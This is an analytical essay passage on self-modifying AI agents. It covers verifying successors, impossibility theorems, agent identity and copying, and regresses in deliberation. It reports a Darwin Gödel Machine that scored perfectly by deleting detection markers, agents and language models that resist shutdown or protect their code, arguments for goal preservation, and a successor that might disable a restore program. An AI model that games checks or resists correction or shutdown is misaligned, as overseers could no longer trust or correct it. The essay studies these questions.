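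Tests also have weaknesses. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce cases in which the agent falsely claimed to have used a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. The system improved its score without solving the problem, which is a different failure from stalling.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an extreme example of this weakness. The possible inputs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and after *t* rewrites the testers try every input up to *t*. Version *t* of the system behaves correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so every version passes its tests despite being unsafe. The example depends on the system's behaviour matching a test schedule fixed in advance. Testers who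 picked inputs at random after each rewrite would very probably catch this system, but they would probably miss one that went wrong on only one input in a trillion.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several authors have used results from logic to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a very capable AI system. These results concern what a checker can certify. Even if they mean that an agent can't verify itself, it takes a further argument to show that the agent would stop making progress and so fall into an intelligence trap.

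In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no procedure can ensure that a superintelligence never does harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, sets out the core of the argument. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of any program creates a new program that does harm if and only if the original finishes. A procedure that could tell whether any given program will do harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. According to the argument, a superintelligence should be able to run any program, so nobody can be sure that it is safe.

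CSER replies that engineers only need to check particular programs, which this theorem allows, just as Turing's does. They can also write complicated code so that it is easier to verify, as they have for an operating system. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, so they assume that a superintelligence might run arbitrary programs in unpredictable ways. CSER answers that designers could build a system that doesn't do this, and that a system that did might not deserve to be called superintelligent.

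CSER is right about what the theorem shows, though it also accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice. The reply applies to a machine's own successors too. The malaria machine writes its successor, so it can choose a form that it knows how to check. If it needs to run a program that it cannot check, it can set a time limit to avoid stalling, though this would not make the program safe.

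Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a different kind of limit, that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system "safe" if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and "trusted" if people assume it is safe. A system counts as an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

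Panigrahy and Sharan's simplest proof adapts Turing's. A program queries the AI system about whether the program itself will stop, then loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops immediately if it is anything else. A safe system cannot answer yes, because that answer would be false. So the program always stops, and anyone who assumes that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, but the system itself must give some other answer. This simple version assumes that the system always answers, but the full proof does not. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through networks, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of definite answers.

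The human has an advantage here only because the program is about the AI system. Somebody could write a similar program about a person, Alice, that loops forever if she says it will stop. Alice could not then correctly say that it will stop, but her neighbours could. Panigrahy and Sharan also mention the standard objection to earlier arguments of this kind, that people cannot be certain of their own soundness either. Under their strict definition of AGI, one failure on a specially constructed program like this disqualifies a system, however well it does at everything else.

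The option of saying "don't know" is the most important part of the set-up for the intelligence trap, because a system that can abstain need not keep working on a question it cannot answer. The theorem doesn't restrict how soon the system abstains or what it does next. The system could stall only if it lacked that option and its goal depended on this particular question.

Gumbau Mezquita's paper comes closer to the malaria machine's situation because it is about systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a checker can in principle verify one fixed, finite system by searching through everything the system might do, though this may take far too long. The paper also covers the step from a safe version to the next, where no algorithm can tell for every program whether a rewrite will change its safety. This result holds under certain conditions, including that the rewriting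 process turns some safe programs into unsafe ones.

Gumbau Mezquita also considers whether a second AI system could check the first, a third could check the second, and so on, but argues that any checker capable enough for the job would also be a self-modifying general system, so its future reliability would be just as hard to certify. The chain would either end with a checker that nobody has checked or continue forever without reaching a certified one. Gumbau Mezquita connects this with what Yampolskiy calls the "verifier regress", the problem of who verifies the verifier.

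The result depends on the checkers being able to rewrite themselves. A small proof checker that never changes doesn't meet that condition, and it can check proofs written by a much more capable system without having to work out for itself what that system will do. Gumbau Mezquita notes that this arrangement prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex to provide. The undecidability result can also fail to apply if the system may choose only from a small set of permitted changes, though that would limit its ability to improve. The paper's claim that only a system that has stopped changing can have lasting certified safety is therefore too strong if applied to every self-modifying system. The paper says that its theorems do not show that such systems are in fact unsafe.

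It also describes a "stalled" mode, in which a self-modifying system stops after each rewrite and waits for a verdict, and an unstalled mode, in which the new version starts work before the check is finished. A stalled system normally resumes when the verdict arrives, but if the checker never returns one, the system waits forever. An unstalled system acts for a while without a certificate, which may be dangerous. The malaria machine could instead keep its old version running during the check, and discard the new version if no verdict came within a month.

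## Does an agent need a definition of its own identity?

A machine that keeps its old version running while it checks a new one has two running programs, and either could count as "the machine". This raises the questions of which running copy an agent should protect, whose future reward counts as its own, and whether a modified successor is still the same agent. The answers affect a decision only if the agent's goal refers to the agent itself and different answers favour different actions. As long as the malaria machine's goal is only about malaria, it can ignore these questions, just as it can ignore doubts about whether it exists.

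### Copies and the word "me"

Suppose engineers offer to copy an AI system that makes 100 paperclips a day and receives 10 units of reward for them. If the system accepts, the original will have to share its wire with the copy, so it will make 70 clips and receive 7 units. The copy, on a faster computer, will make 120 clips and receive 12 units.

If the system's goal is "more paperclips in the world", it compares 190 clips with 100 and accepts. It would accept even if the engineers planned to delete the original afterwards, because the copy alone makes 120. It never has to work out which of the two is really itself.

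If the goal is "more reward to me", the system needs a rule for who counts as "me".

| Who counts as "me" | Reward without copying | Reward with copying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original process | 10 | 7 | Refuse |
| Every process running this program, added up | 10 | 19 | Accept |
| One of the two, with equal chances | 10 | 9.5 | Refuse |
| The newest process | 10 | 12 | Accept |

Each rule gives the system an answer, although the answers differ. A system unsure which rule to use could give each a weight. If it gives weight *p* to adding up the rewards and 1 − *p* to counting only the original, copying is worth 7 + 12*p*, which is more than 10 when *p* is above 25%. The system would get stuck only if its goal came with no rule and it refused to choose one, or if it demanded proof that its rule was the true one.

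The copy's behavior depends on whether "me" works as a name or as an indexical, a word such as "I" or "here" whose reference changes with the speaker. A copy that inherits the goal "more reward to machine 1" works for machine 1, while a copy that inherits "more reward to this machine" works for itself and competes with the original for wire.

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that goals of the competing kind are likely to be the default. Training usually has to reward a system for its own actions, because a system rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little. If Salib is right, "more reward to me" is a realistic example of such a goal, and an agent with that goal has good reason to think carefully before copying itself.

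### Preserving the goal instead of the self

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system will usually try to keep its goal from changing, because a future version with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. Bostrom agrees, and considers keeping the same goal more fundamental than survival for a software agent. An agent that can move to another computer or make exact duplicates of itself loses little when one copy ends, provided that another carries on with the same goal. People seem to put survival first, which Bostrom explains by saying that they usually want survival for its own sake.

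On this view, the malaria machine only has to estimate how well its successor will fight malaria, not decide whether the successor is the same agent.

However, an agent does not automatically preserve its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present goal. An agent that judged the future by the goal it would have then could rewrite its goal to get an easy perfect score, as the sliding-block puzzle program did.

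A self-referential goal can also change meaning while its wording stays the same. The copied paperclip system's goal has exactly the same words as the original's, but "me" now refers to a different machine.

### Agents with a fixed rule

Designers can avoid the problem by giving an agent a fixed definition of itself, even a crude one. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) models idealised agents with unlimited computing power, in environments that can read, change or delete their code. The "survival agent" scores 1 at each step if its code is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. This rule counts a version that was deleted and later restored as the same agent, but not a version with one bug fixed. Few philosophers would accept this definition of identity, but it lets the agent score every outcome.

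The rule can still lead to poor behaviour. In one environment, a certain action makes the agent's code disappear for one step and then return. Once the survival agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes that action again. If the action later became harmless, or even useful, the agent would never find out. It has stopped exploring, but it is not in an intelligence trap, because it has no open question and is still achieving its goal.

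Ring and Orseau also describe a reward-seeking agent with a "delusion box", a device for altering its own inputs. The agent uses the box to keep its reward at the maximum, so the only remaining danger is a change to its code. They show that in a simple case, where the only possible replacement is a program that receives no reward, this agent's best policy is identical to the survival agent's. An agent can therefore protect its own code even when its goal doesn't refer to that code.

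Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested how language models behave after learning different meanings of "I". They trained five versions of each of five openly available models, each version on 1,200 short dialogues that gave one meaning. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but contained no wishes or value judgements. The models then chose between options in invented situations. On average, the versions trained on each meaning were between 8 and 52 percentage points more likely than the original models to reject a change that would end the thing they identified with.

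The table gives the average percentage of answers in three of the other situations. In two, engineers propose to shut the model down and give its work to another system. In the third, the model chooses how to train its successor.

| Meaning of "I" | Accepts shutdown if an identical copy takes over | Accepts shutdown if an unrelated system takes over | Trains its successor as its own continuation |
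|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 47 | 58 | 4 |
| The file of trained parameters | 74 | 18 | 11 |
| The running process | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| The model family | 74 | 28 | 48 |
| The goal | 95 | 52 | 44 |
| The preferences | 84 | 13 | 43 |

A model that identified with its parameters usually accepted deletion if the same parameters would run elsewhere, while one that identified with its running process rarely did. The definition therefore strongly affected the models' choices, at least in hypothetical situations with a fixed list of options. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they don't know how much the results vary between training runs.

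The study gives only weak evidence about stalling, because Hao and Ho excluded undecided answers from these percentages. They also point out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on how their models should behave don't settle what a model's "I" refers to, which is more useful for the trap argument. Those models still write code and answer questions, so an agent can do a lot of work without a definition of itself.

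### When a goal no longer fits the world

An agent can also start with a clear rule that stops working when its model of the world changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers agents that replace their ontology, meaning their model of what the world contains. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the agent can no longer use its goal to determine which states are good. A goal about "me" could similarly fail if an agent that believed it was a single process discovered that it was running on three machines.

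De Blanc claims that an agent has to resolve such a crisis before it can plan how to achieve its goals. This is a good argument for premise 3, because an agent can't choose the best action if it has no way to score any of them. The argument doesn't depend on an unusual demand for certainty.

But the agent can resolve the crisis with an approximate translation. De Blanc imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five positions. De Blanc's method tries to match the states of the new model with those of the old one so that both models predict the effects of actions and the agent's observations about equally well. A simple search program matched the positions as follows.

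| New position | Matching old position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent gives each new position the utility of the old positions it matches. The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, so the agent walks to the end. The method also works when the match is less obvious. If the original goal had been to stand in position 3, the new position 4 would get a utility of 1 and the new position 3 about 0.5. The agent would go to the new position 4 without deciding which new position was "really" the old position 3.

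De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also wouldn't settle every question about copies. A translation based on the structure of the two models would give the agent no basis for favouring one of three identical processes, but the agent would still have to choose whether to add up their rewards or average them.

An agent could try to avoid the crisis by defining its goal entirely in terms of its own inputs, which don't change when its model of the world does. De Blanc dislikes this solution because designers care about the world, and inputs are only a proxy for it. Copying the agent also brings the problem back, since each copy receives its own stream of inputs.

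The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that some questions about identity have no answer, and that people can stop asking them without losing anything important. In one of his thought experiments, surgeons replace his cells with cells like those of the actress Greta Garbo. If they replace a few, he survives, and if they replace all of them, the result is a replica of Garbo. Parfit thought it very hard to believe that one particular cell marks the boundary between these outcomes. In the middle cases, he said, someone could know everything that had happened to the cells, memories and character, and there would be no further fact about whether the resulting person was still Parfit.

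In another case, surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. They are two different people, so he can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. But he would clearly have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and Parfit argued that a second successful transplant can't make the outcome as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character, whether or not it amounts to identity.

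The paperclip system could use this idea by caring about each future process in proportion to how closely it is connected to the present one. If the copy would keep only half of the system's memories, the system might choose to count the copy's reward at half value, though Parfit's argument doesn't specify that weight. Copying would then be worth 7 + 0.5 × 12 = 13 units, and the system would accept.

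Some philosophers reject Parfit's view. Richard Swinburne holds that a person has a soul, so there is always a fact about who survives, even if nobody can discover it. An agent that believed this about itself, and whose goal depended on that fact, could satisfy premises 1 and 2. But the question could trap the agent only if it also refused every substitute, such as caring about psychological continuity instead.

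### Changing the standard of comparison

An agent that can rewrite all of its code could also rewrite the part that determines whether it is still the same agent. Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that this undermines the agent's ability to refer to itself. The paper represents the system with three operations. The update *U* changes the system, the difference operation *D* labels its parts to distinguish them, and the self-representation *R* uses those labels to describe the whole.

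Perrier tests whether the order of the operations matters, using the quantity

$$[U, D] = UD - DU$$

If this is zero, labelling the parts before the update gives the same result as labelling them afterwards, so the update has preserved the distinctions the labels mark. A nonzero value means the update has disturbed those distinctions.

A machine with two memory cells, labelled 1 and 2, illustrates the problem. It describes itself by multiplying the number in each cell by that cell's label. When it updates, it swaps the two numbers. It starts with 5 in cell 1 and 0 in cell 2.

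1. If it describes itself first, it gets (5, 0). Applying the swap to that description gives (0, 5).
2. If it swaps the numbers first, the cells hold (0, 5). Its new description is (0, 10).

The two results differ, so the machine's new description of itself doesn't match its old description carried through the update. Perrier proves that a mismatch in the labels spreads to any description built from them, except where the terms cancel out. Perrier compares this with the sentence "this sentence is false", where the context that normally fixes what "this" refers to also fails to separate the reference from the thing it describes. Perrier sees a related pattern in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), which studies agents that need proofs about their successors.

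Perrier concludes that such a system has an identity only relative to something an observer chooses to hold fixed. In the two-cell machine, the total is always 5, so an observer who tracked the total would say nothing had changed.

The result assumes that the system's states behave like vectors and that its operations are linear, which means roughly that they treat each part of a sum separately. It also assumes that the system builds its self-description from the labels and from things the update leaves unchanged, and that the update disturbs every labelled part. Perrier says that existing systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, don't meet this last condition because something in them stays fixed.

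Perrier expects a superintelligence to meet it because a maximally adaptable system can change any part of itself. But such a system need not change every part at once. Sailors can replace every plank of a ship at sea if they always leave enough planks in place to keep it afloat. An agent could likewise revise one standard at a time and use the others to check the result.

The two-cell machine meets all the conditions, yet it can keep working, swapping its numbers forever. The theorem therefore supports premise 2 for an agent that wants a standard of identity no update could disturb, but it doesn't show that an agent would want such a standard or would stop working without one.

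### Refusing to improve

Salib's main argument gives an agent a different reason to be wary of its successors. He first posted the paper on 13 May 2023, and Lawfare published a version a year later. The economist Joshua Gans had made a similar case with formal models, but Salib doubts two of his assumptions: that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gaining power, and that it couldn't solve the problem of controlling them.

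Salib argues that a more capable AI threatens the system that created it for the same reasons it threatens people. Suppose designers train an AI to make paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal. It then trains a smarter successor with the same reward signal. The successor discovers that casting is more efficient and learns to value casting instead. By the designers' standard this is an improvement, but the first AI has created a powerful rival for its metal. If the first AI foresees this, it will decline to build the successor until it knows how to give the successor the right goals.

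Identity plays almost no part in this argument. Salib says in a footnote that the argument is about preserving the content of goals, so it can set aside puzzles such as the Ship of Theseus (whether a ship is still the same after all its planks have been replaced). An AI that edits its own code faces the same danger, because the edited version might no longer value bending.

Salib predicts that AI systems will learn to recognise this risk before they can improve themselves, and will learn to improve themselves before they can do it safely. Progress would then pause at roughly human level, if the AI systems had any influence over it. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues instead that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any goal.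 Salib accepts that greater ability is useful, but doubts that the original AI would benefit.

Readers have objected that many improvements are much safer than training a successor, such as running on faster chips, or making small changes and keeping backups. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but notes that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people could notice, and that a very large increase in speed might still change the AI's goals. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, answered the point about small changes to the AI's own code by saying that a version with new goals would not want to go back to the old ones. This is a good reply if the new version controls the backups. A separate program could restore the old version automatically, though a much smarter successor might find a way to disable it.

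Whether the AI refuses also depends on what happens if it does nothing. In the earlier figures, the malaria machine had to be at least 93% sure that its successor was sound before switching it on, because carrying on alone was worth 20. If doing nothing would instead let a rival take over, an outcome worth −500 to the machine, the threshold falls to about 45%. Salib recognises that competition could push AIs into improving themselves, but thinks they might avoid this by showing each other their code, which would make agreements easier to trust.

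An AI that refuses for these reasons has compared its options and reached a decision, so it has not stalled. It can keep acting in the physical world with the abilities it has, even if those abilities plateau because it never learns to control a successor.

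## Can an agent decide when to stop without deliberating for ever?

An AI that compares its options before building a successor needs a way to decide how long to spend on the comparison. Researchers who study bounded rationality suggest weighing the likely benefit of another hour of thought against its drawbacks. But estimating the benefit also takes thought, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend on the estimate, and then how long to spend on that decision. If each decision had to wait for the next, the agent would never act. Deciding when to stop could therefore stall the agent even if it never met an unprovable theorem or an ill-defined word.

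### Three robots and a bomb

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are both on a wagon, and R1 pulls the wagon out of the room to get the battery. R1 knows the bomb is on the wagon, but does not work out that the bomb will come along too.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started another proof, when the bomb explodes. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of irrelevant implications.

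Each of R2D1's steps is easy, but there are far too many of them. A timer alone would not save the battery, because the robot also has to consider the important facts early. If R2D1 had to act on its best plan one minute before the explosion, and had spent its time on the walls and the wheels, it might well pull out the wagon with the bomb on it, as R1 did. Better probabilities would not solve this problem. Dennett imagines an R1D1 that knows the exact probability of every detectable effect of its actions, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the wagon. It would still have to find that number among all the others before the bomb went off.

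Dennett uses the robots to introduce the "frame problem". The original, technical version was the problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged without writing a separate axiom for each fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes that version as "more-or-less solved". Dennett means the broader problem of how an agent finds the few facts that matter in time to use them.

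He also quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who imagines giving someone a puzzle about ferrying three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a small boat. The person suggests using a bridge, then a helicopter. When McCarthy explains the intended solution, the person objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it. Nobody could rule out every such possibility in advance. People assume that the situation is normal and change their minds if they learn otherwise, which a certainty requirement forbids.

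The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking" (quoted in Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). He worried that almost any belief might turn out to bear on a decision, so an agent can't know which ones it can safely ignore. Sperber and Wilson had proposed that people attend to information that promises a large effect for little effort. They concede that this does not solve the problem as Fodor defines it, but think their critics take his definition too seriously. Deise (2008) argues in a doctoral dissertation that Fodor relies on a standard of rationality that no agent can satisfy, and recommends one that an agent could at least in principle meet. If Deise is right, Hamlet's problem and the intelligence trap both arise from an impossible standard.

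### The economists' regress

Economists met the problem when they tried to include the cost of thinking in their models. Savage, who later wrote about betting on a digit of pi, already suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as one more act to decide on would lead to an endless regress. Conlisk (1996), in *Why Bounded Rationality?*, sets it out by writing P for the original problem and F for the operation of adding the cost of solving a problem to the problem itself. For the malaria machine, the first three levels are:

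- P: should it switch on its successor?
- F(P): how long should it test the successor before choosing?
- F(F(P)): how long should it spend working out how long to test?

Conlisk asks why an agent that cannot find the best answer to P should be able to find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated. *Cognitive Economics*, a set of notes on an economics blog, goes further and calls F(P) "almost always a strictly harder decision". In the huge literature on choice, Conlisk found only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, one by Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser, one by Holly Smith and one by Barton Lipman.

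A theory can contain an infinite regress without being faulty. *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* (Mongin, 2000) gives the example of two players who both know the rules of a game, know that the other knows them, and so on without end. The players never have to work through these levels one by one, because a finite definition captures the same idea. Mongin calls a regress of decisions harmless if the recommended decision stays the same from some level onwards, and vicious if it never settles.

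A regress about the best decision may never settle, because each level can overturn the one below. Suppose 100 patients have malaria, half with each of two strains. Drug A cures everyone with the first strain and 80% of those with the second, and drug B does the reverse. Giving each patient the right drug cures all 100, while giving everyone drug A cures 90. If working out the right drug for each patient uses resources that could have cured 15 other people, the net result is 85, so drug A for everyone is better. But making that comparison also uses resources, and a rule that skipped it might do better still. Mongin adds that looking for the best option might itself do worse than another method, such as satisficing.

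Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, reports that Mongin finds a solution only when the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the state of the world. An agent with such a procedure would stop deliberating, but it would act like a doctor who prescribes drug A without examining the patient, so this hardly solves the problem.

### Ending the regress

The regress shows that an agent cannot justify its choice at every level, but a machine can run without a justification. Its designers give it a program, and the processor carries out the first instruction without deciding how to decide. If the program includes the line "after 100 hours, take the best option found so far", the machine stops after 100 hours even if 90 would have been better. The philosopher Lin points out that people stop at some finite level every day, and that we need to explain why it is rational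 to stop there.

Part of the explanation is that thinking at the higher levels can gain little. In the malaria example, thinking at all levels combined can gain at most 10.2 units on average, the value of a perfect test. If engineers let thinking use up at most 1 unit of value in total, and the machine makes sensible use of whatever it learns, on average it ends up at most 1 unit worse off than if it had chosen immediately, even if it divides its effort between the levels badly. The limit doesn't have to be the best one to prevent a stall.

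Most economists who model the cost of thinking stop at F(P). Conlisk thinks this is sensible, since asking how much to deliberate about deliberation seems "overly convoluted". He quotes the economist Leif Johansen's remark that at some point a person has to decide on intuitive grounds.

Thorstad defends stopping early on philosophical grounds. He treats acting, deliberating and choosing a way to deliberate as separate problems, each with its own standard of success. An agent can deliberate well and still take a bad action, just as a sensible search for a hotel may end in a poor room. Each problem can have a solution even if no single solution covers them all. At a high enough level the right answer may be to do nothing, because nobody is good at twelfth-order deliberation and it takes too much time and effort. An agent also faces only the levels where it has a choice to make. People may handle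 the level above ordinary deliberation largely through feelings, such as a sense that an answer is wrong, which don't require long calculation.

In *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, Lipman (1991) tries to show that the regress does not undermine choosing the best way to decide. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a second option that pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The rules determine which option is better, but the agent does not know which. It could do the calculation, try an approximation or buy a book of algorithms. Each of these has its own uncertainties, so Lipman adds options for resolving those, then options for resolving the uncertainties about the added options, and so on.

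Lipman asks whether this list ever becomes complete, so that it already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about the options on it. Mathematicians call such a list a fixed point. Lipman shows that the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on lead to a fixed point if each computation has finitely many possible results, procedures have a limit on their number of steps, and there is a finite limit on how many levels of uncertainty one computation can draw on. Without such conditions, a procedure could use a level-1 computation, then a level-2 one, then a level-3 one, and so on, and would then belong to no finite level. Lipman then continues the list beyond all the finite levels, using a mathematical method of counting past infinity. He proves that the extended list always reaches a fixed point if there is some limit, possibly an infinite one, on how much uncertainty a single computation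 can draw on.

The agent does not have to work through these levels, which are part of the economist's analysis. It just takes the option that seems best. This answers the objection that "choose the best procedure" makes no sense for a limited agent. But Lipman's proof does not show how to construct the list, and the agent's view of its options may be badly wrong. He also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself. His model includes procedures that compute for ever, which is the most important detail for the trap argument. He allows them partly because no algorithm can tell in general which procedures finish, so an agent should not be assumed to know. An agent at Lipman's fixed point could therefore still choose an endless search if it mistakenly thought that was best. His results also hold if every procedure has a maximum number of steps, which would rule out such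 a search.

**Learned and evolved rules.** Conlisk suspects that the only real escape is some form of learning or adaptation. An agent that has made thousands of similar decisions can keep the stopping habits that worked without calculating why they worked. Engineers could train the malaria machine on problems with known solutions and penalise wasted hours, so that it learns to give up at about the right time.

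Such habits need not be optimal. Conlisk says that adaptation leads to the best amount of thought only if the agent faces a long series of problems that all require the same amount, and actually settles on it. A machine trying to prove its own reasoning sound for the first time has no such series. Habits can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. Dennett mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which is said to inspect its burrow again and again if someone keeps moving its prey (though observers have also seen wasps give up after a few rounds). Evolution had given the wasp a good routine but no limit on repeating it, and a simple counter would have ended the loop.

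### When nobody knows whether a problem has a solution

The agent that gave up after seven failed hours started with an estimate of its chance of success, but an agent facing a new kind of proof may not have one. It also can't rely on a general test of whether its search will end, because Turing proved that no such test exists.

Some rules work without an estimate. Suppose the malaria machine can search for a proof that its successor is safe, which may take any length of time or never end, or can build a simpler successor that it knows how to check, which takes 20 hours. It decides to search for up to 20 hours and then switch. If it finds a proof after 15 hours, it has lost nothing. At worst, it finds no proof and finishes after 40 hours, twice as long as if it had built the simpler successor immediately. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a beginner choosing between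 renting and buying skis without knowing how often they will go skiing.

The rule requires the machine to know how long its alternative takes. If it doesn't know this for any of its methods, it can divide its time among them by dovetailing, as the Gödel machine does with its task and its proof search. Suppose method A never finishes, method B needs 1,000 hours and method C needs 20, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it starts with A and waits for it to finish, it never reaches the others. If it gives each method a third of its time, C finishes by hour 60, after 20 hours of running time.

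With *k* methods in equal shares, where method *i* would take *t<sub>i</sub>* hours alone, the total time *T* until the first one succeeds satisfies

$$T \le k \cdot \min_i t_i$$

The shares need not be equal. A method that needs *t* hours on its own and gets a fraction *w* of the time finishes after at most *t*/*w* hours. The malaria machine could therefore spend 1% of its time on an impossible proof instead of half, and lose very little. Any share above zero eventually gives a method all the time it needs, so the machine can avoid a stall without first working out the best shares.

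Leonid Levin extended this idea in 1973 to all possible programs. Equal shares are impossible here because there are infinitely many programs, so Levin search gives shorter programs more time. A program *p* that is ℓ(*p*) bits long gets a share of about 2<sup>−ℓ(*p*)</sup>. If it would find and check a solution in *t* steps, the search takes at most about

$$2^{\ell(p)} \cdot t$$

steps. This multiplier stays the same however large the individual problem becomes, so for many theoretical purposes Levin search is as fast as the best program anyone could write. In practice the multiplier is usually hopeless. It is about a million for a program of 20 bits and about 10<sup>30</sup> for one of 100 bits, and useful programs are often much longer. Schmidhuber and colleagues later built versions that give more time to instructions that helped with earlier problems, which reduces the waste if the new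 problem is similar.

Levin search needs a way to recognise a solution. It can look for a mathematical proof because a small program can check each step. It cannot answer "Which of these two copies is me?" unless the agent has already chosen a standard for the answer. The search also never ends if no solution exists. For a yes-or-no question in mathematics, the machine can alternate between looking for a proof and looking for a disproof, and will eventually find one if its formal system contains either. If the system contains neither, both searches go on for ever, but they use only the share of computing time the machine has given them.

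Dovetailing does not help if the main task cannot start until the subproblem is settled. R2D1 could divide its time among a hundred lines of reasoning and still lose the battery. Such an agent needs a deadline and a default action to take when time runs out.

### A choice on the boundary

Even a deadline cannot guarantee a clean decision. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed why in "Buridan's Principle", a paper written in 1984 and published in 2012. The principle is that nobody can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on something that varies continuously. Its name comes from a story, traditionally associated with the philosopher Jean Buridan, about an ass that starves half-way between two equal piles of hay.

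Lamport's argument needs only a line with one pile of hay at position 0 and another at position 1. Write *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) for where the ass is after *t* minutes if it starts at *x*. An ass that starts at either pile stays there, so

$$A_t(0) = 0, \qquad A_t(1) = 1$$

If a tiny change in the starting point makes only a tiny change in where the ass is at time *t*, then *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) takes every value between 0 and 1 as *x* varies. For some starting point it equals ½, and the ass is still in the middle. This holds for any *t*, so no amount of time is enough for the ass to reach one end from every starting point.

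Sending the ass to the left if it is undecided at noon doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to determine whether it is undecided, when it may have just begun to drift to the right. This is again a yes-or-no choice based on a continuous quantity. One of Lamport's examples is a driver who must either stop at a railway crossing or drive across before the train arrives, and who could hesitate for too long.

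A computer that compares two stored numbers avoids the problem because the comparison takes a known number of steps. The malaria machine can therefore check whether a stored estimate is above its 93% threshold without getting stuck. The problem arises earlier, when a continuous signal from outside becomes a stored 0 or 1. For example, an engineer might press the stop button at the instant the computer checks it.

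Chip designers call the result metastability. The circuit that stores a bit has two stable states and a balance point between them, like a ball on a ridge between two valleys. If the input changes at the wrong moment, the voltage can start very close to the balance point. Any small difference *v* from that point then grows exponentially:

$$v(t) = v_0 \, e^{t/\tau}$$

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the initial difference and τ is a time constant that depends on the circuit. The circuit is still undecided at time *t* only if *v*<sub>0</sub> was smaller than some threshold multiplied by *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>, so the chance that it is still undecided falls as *e*<sup>−*t*/τ</sup>. After 30τ the chance is about 10<sup>−13</sup>. The table shows the effect of waiting longer in a hypothetical circuit that receives two million badly timed inputs a second.

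| Waiting time | Chance that one badly timed input is still unresolved | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10τ | 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | About a hundredth of a second |
| 20τ | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 4 minutes |
| 30τ | 9 × 10<sup>−14</sup> | 2 months |
| 40τ | 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 3,700 years |
| 50τ | 2 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 82 million years |

If τ is 20 trillionths of a second, 50τ is a billionth of a second. Designers can make the failure so rare that other faults matter far more, but they cannot reduce its chance to zero. They also have to choose which kind of failure to accept. One type of circuit waits until the voltage has settled, so its answer is clean but could take any length of time. Another reads the voltage at a fixed moment, and has a tiny chance of passing on a value that one part of the chip treats as 0 and another as 1. Lamport's argument rules out an agent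 having both a fixed deadline and absolute certainty of a clean decision.

This kind of indecision threatens a superintelligence far less than an endless proof search does. The circuit's own physics pushes it away from the balance point, so the circuit soon settles if left alone. A search for an impossible proof gets no closer to finishing however long it runs, so it needs a limit to stop it.

### Whether the agent would keep its limits

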